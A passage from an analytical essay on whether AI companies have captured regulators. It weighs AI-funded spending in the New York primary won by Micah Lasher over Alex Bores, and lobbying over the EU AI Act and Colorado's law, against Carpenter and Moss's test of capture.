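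Other things could also have decided the primary. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Nadler, who is retiring, had chosen Lasher to succeed him, and that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. That is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

More AI money supported Bores than opposed him, by either of two estimates. AInauten puts spending by groups with ties to Anthropic at $19.26 million. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* estimates that AI groups spent roughly $20 million on the race in total, which would leave about $12 million for Bores. The attacks may have helped him, since *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) describes his popularity as surging after the network made him a target.

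A defeat after heavy spending is therefore only weak evidence that the spending worked. Suppose a group opposes ten candidates who each have a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway. It can expect six defeats without changing a vote, and can then advertise all six as victories. A better test would compare candidates the group attacked with similar ones it did not, or follow polls in one race before and after the advertisements began. The wider results do not suggest great power over voters. Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies on both sides were getting very little for their money.

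Even proof that the money caused Bores's defeat would not establish capture, because the RAISE Act was already law and his primary loss did not change it. Lasher had co-sponsored the act, so voters did not replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent.

The more plausible route to capture is through other politicians. Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Newsday 2026). A legislator might drop a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign against her, and the network would then have influenced policy without spending anything in her district. This would leave almost no trace, but researchers could check whether legislators who face competitive elections sponsored fewer AI bills after the network named Bores as a target, while those in safe seats sponsored as many as before.

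Leading the Future's intent is much clearer than its effect. It openly opposed Bores because of his AI legislation. Its donors may sincerely believe that laws like his are harmful, but the looser reading of Carpenter and Moss's test requires only that they intended the change in policy.

### How opposition to the rules could serve the public

Companies are often the first to notice bad rules. OpenAI had a good objection to the French clause on misuse, since a law should not penalise a company for investigating how people abuse its product. Legislators who ignored such objections because they came from industry would write worse laws.

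Some independent scholars also think the EU demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the delay only postponed the problem. Someone who shares her view would say the industry's lobbying achieved too little. Applying the rules without standards could also have hurt the public directly, if hospitals or schools had given up useful tools because nobody could tell them how to comply.

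The case for preemption is that AI models are used across state borders and complying with many different state laws is expensive. If complying with each state's law cost $200,000 a year, complying with fifty would cost $10 million a year, a much heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI or Google. A single national law would therefore help small competitors most. Many critics who accuse Anthropic of using regulation to crush start-ups find this argument attractive, which is consistent with their concern for small companies.

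These arguments do not support everything the companies asked for. The cost of a patchwork is a reason to have one standard, but the 2025 ban would have left most of the country with none. Missing standards justified postponing the rules that depended on them, but the 46 executives also wanted to pause rules that already had a code of practice to follow. A company that asks for more than its own argument supports gives critics better evidence of capture than one that only opposes a rule.

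### How the two charges compare

| Part of the test | Companies sought protection from rivals | Companies weakened or delayed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the public interest | Weak: critics seldom say how strict the rules should be | Fair: the EU and Colorado had already enacted laws whose aims provide a standard |
| Shift in policy | Weak: Congress never created a licensing agency, and SB 53 mostly spares small developers | Good: the EU postponed its high-risk rules and Colorado replaced its law |
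| Action and intent | Fair: companies asked for rules, but their motives are disputed | Good: companies asked for lighter rules and paid for campaigns against strict ones |
| Effect | Weak: there is little change to explain | Fair: companies plausibly contributed, but so did governments, missing standards and legislators' own doubts |

The evidence of corrosive capture is stronger on every part, though the gap on the first part is smaller than it looks. The legislators who set the aims of the EU and Colorado laws also approved the later changes, and they may have learned that the first versions were mistaken. Showing that the changes harmed the public would require evidence about what the original rules would have prevented.

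Intent is easier to show when companies lobby against rules, partly because of what they can say in public. Many voters think regulation costs too much, so a company that opposes a rule can admit that it wants a lighter one, but no company can say publicly that it supports a safety rule because the rule would ruin competitors. Investigators would therefore find more documents about corrosive capture even if both kinds were equally common.

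The comparison is more reliable for changes in policy, since laws are public whether companies lobby for stricter or weaker rules. Critics who allege corrosive capture can point to duties that the EU postponed or Colorado removed, and then argue about why, but those who allege entry-barrier capture still need to find an AI law that keeps competitors out without a good safety reason.
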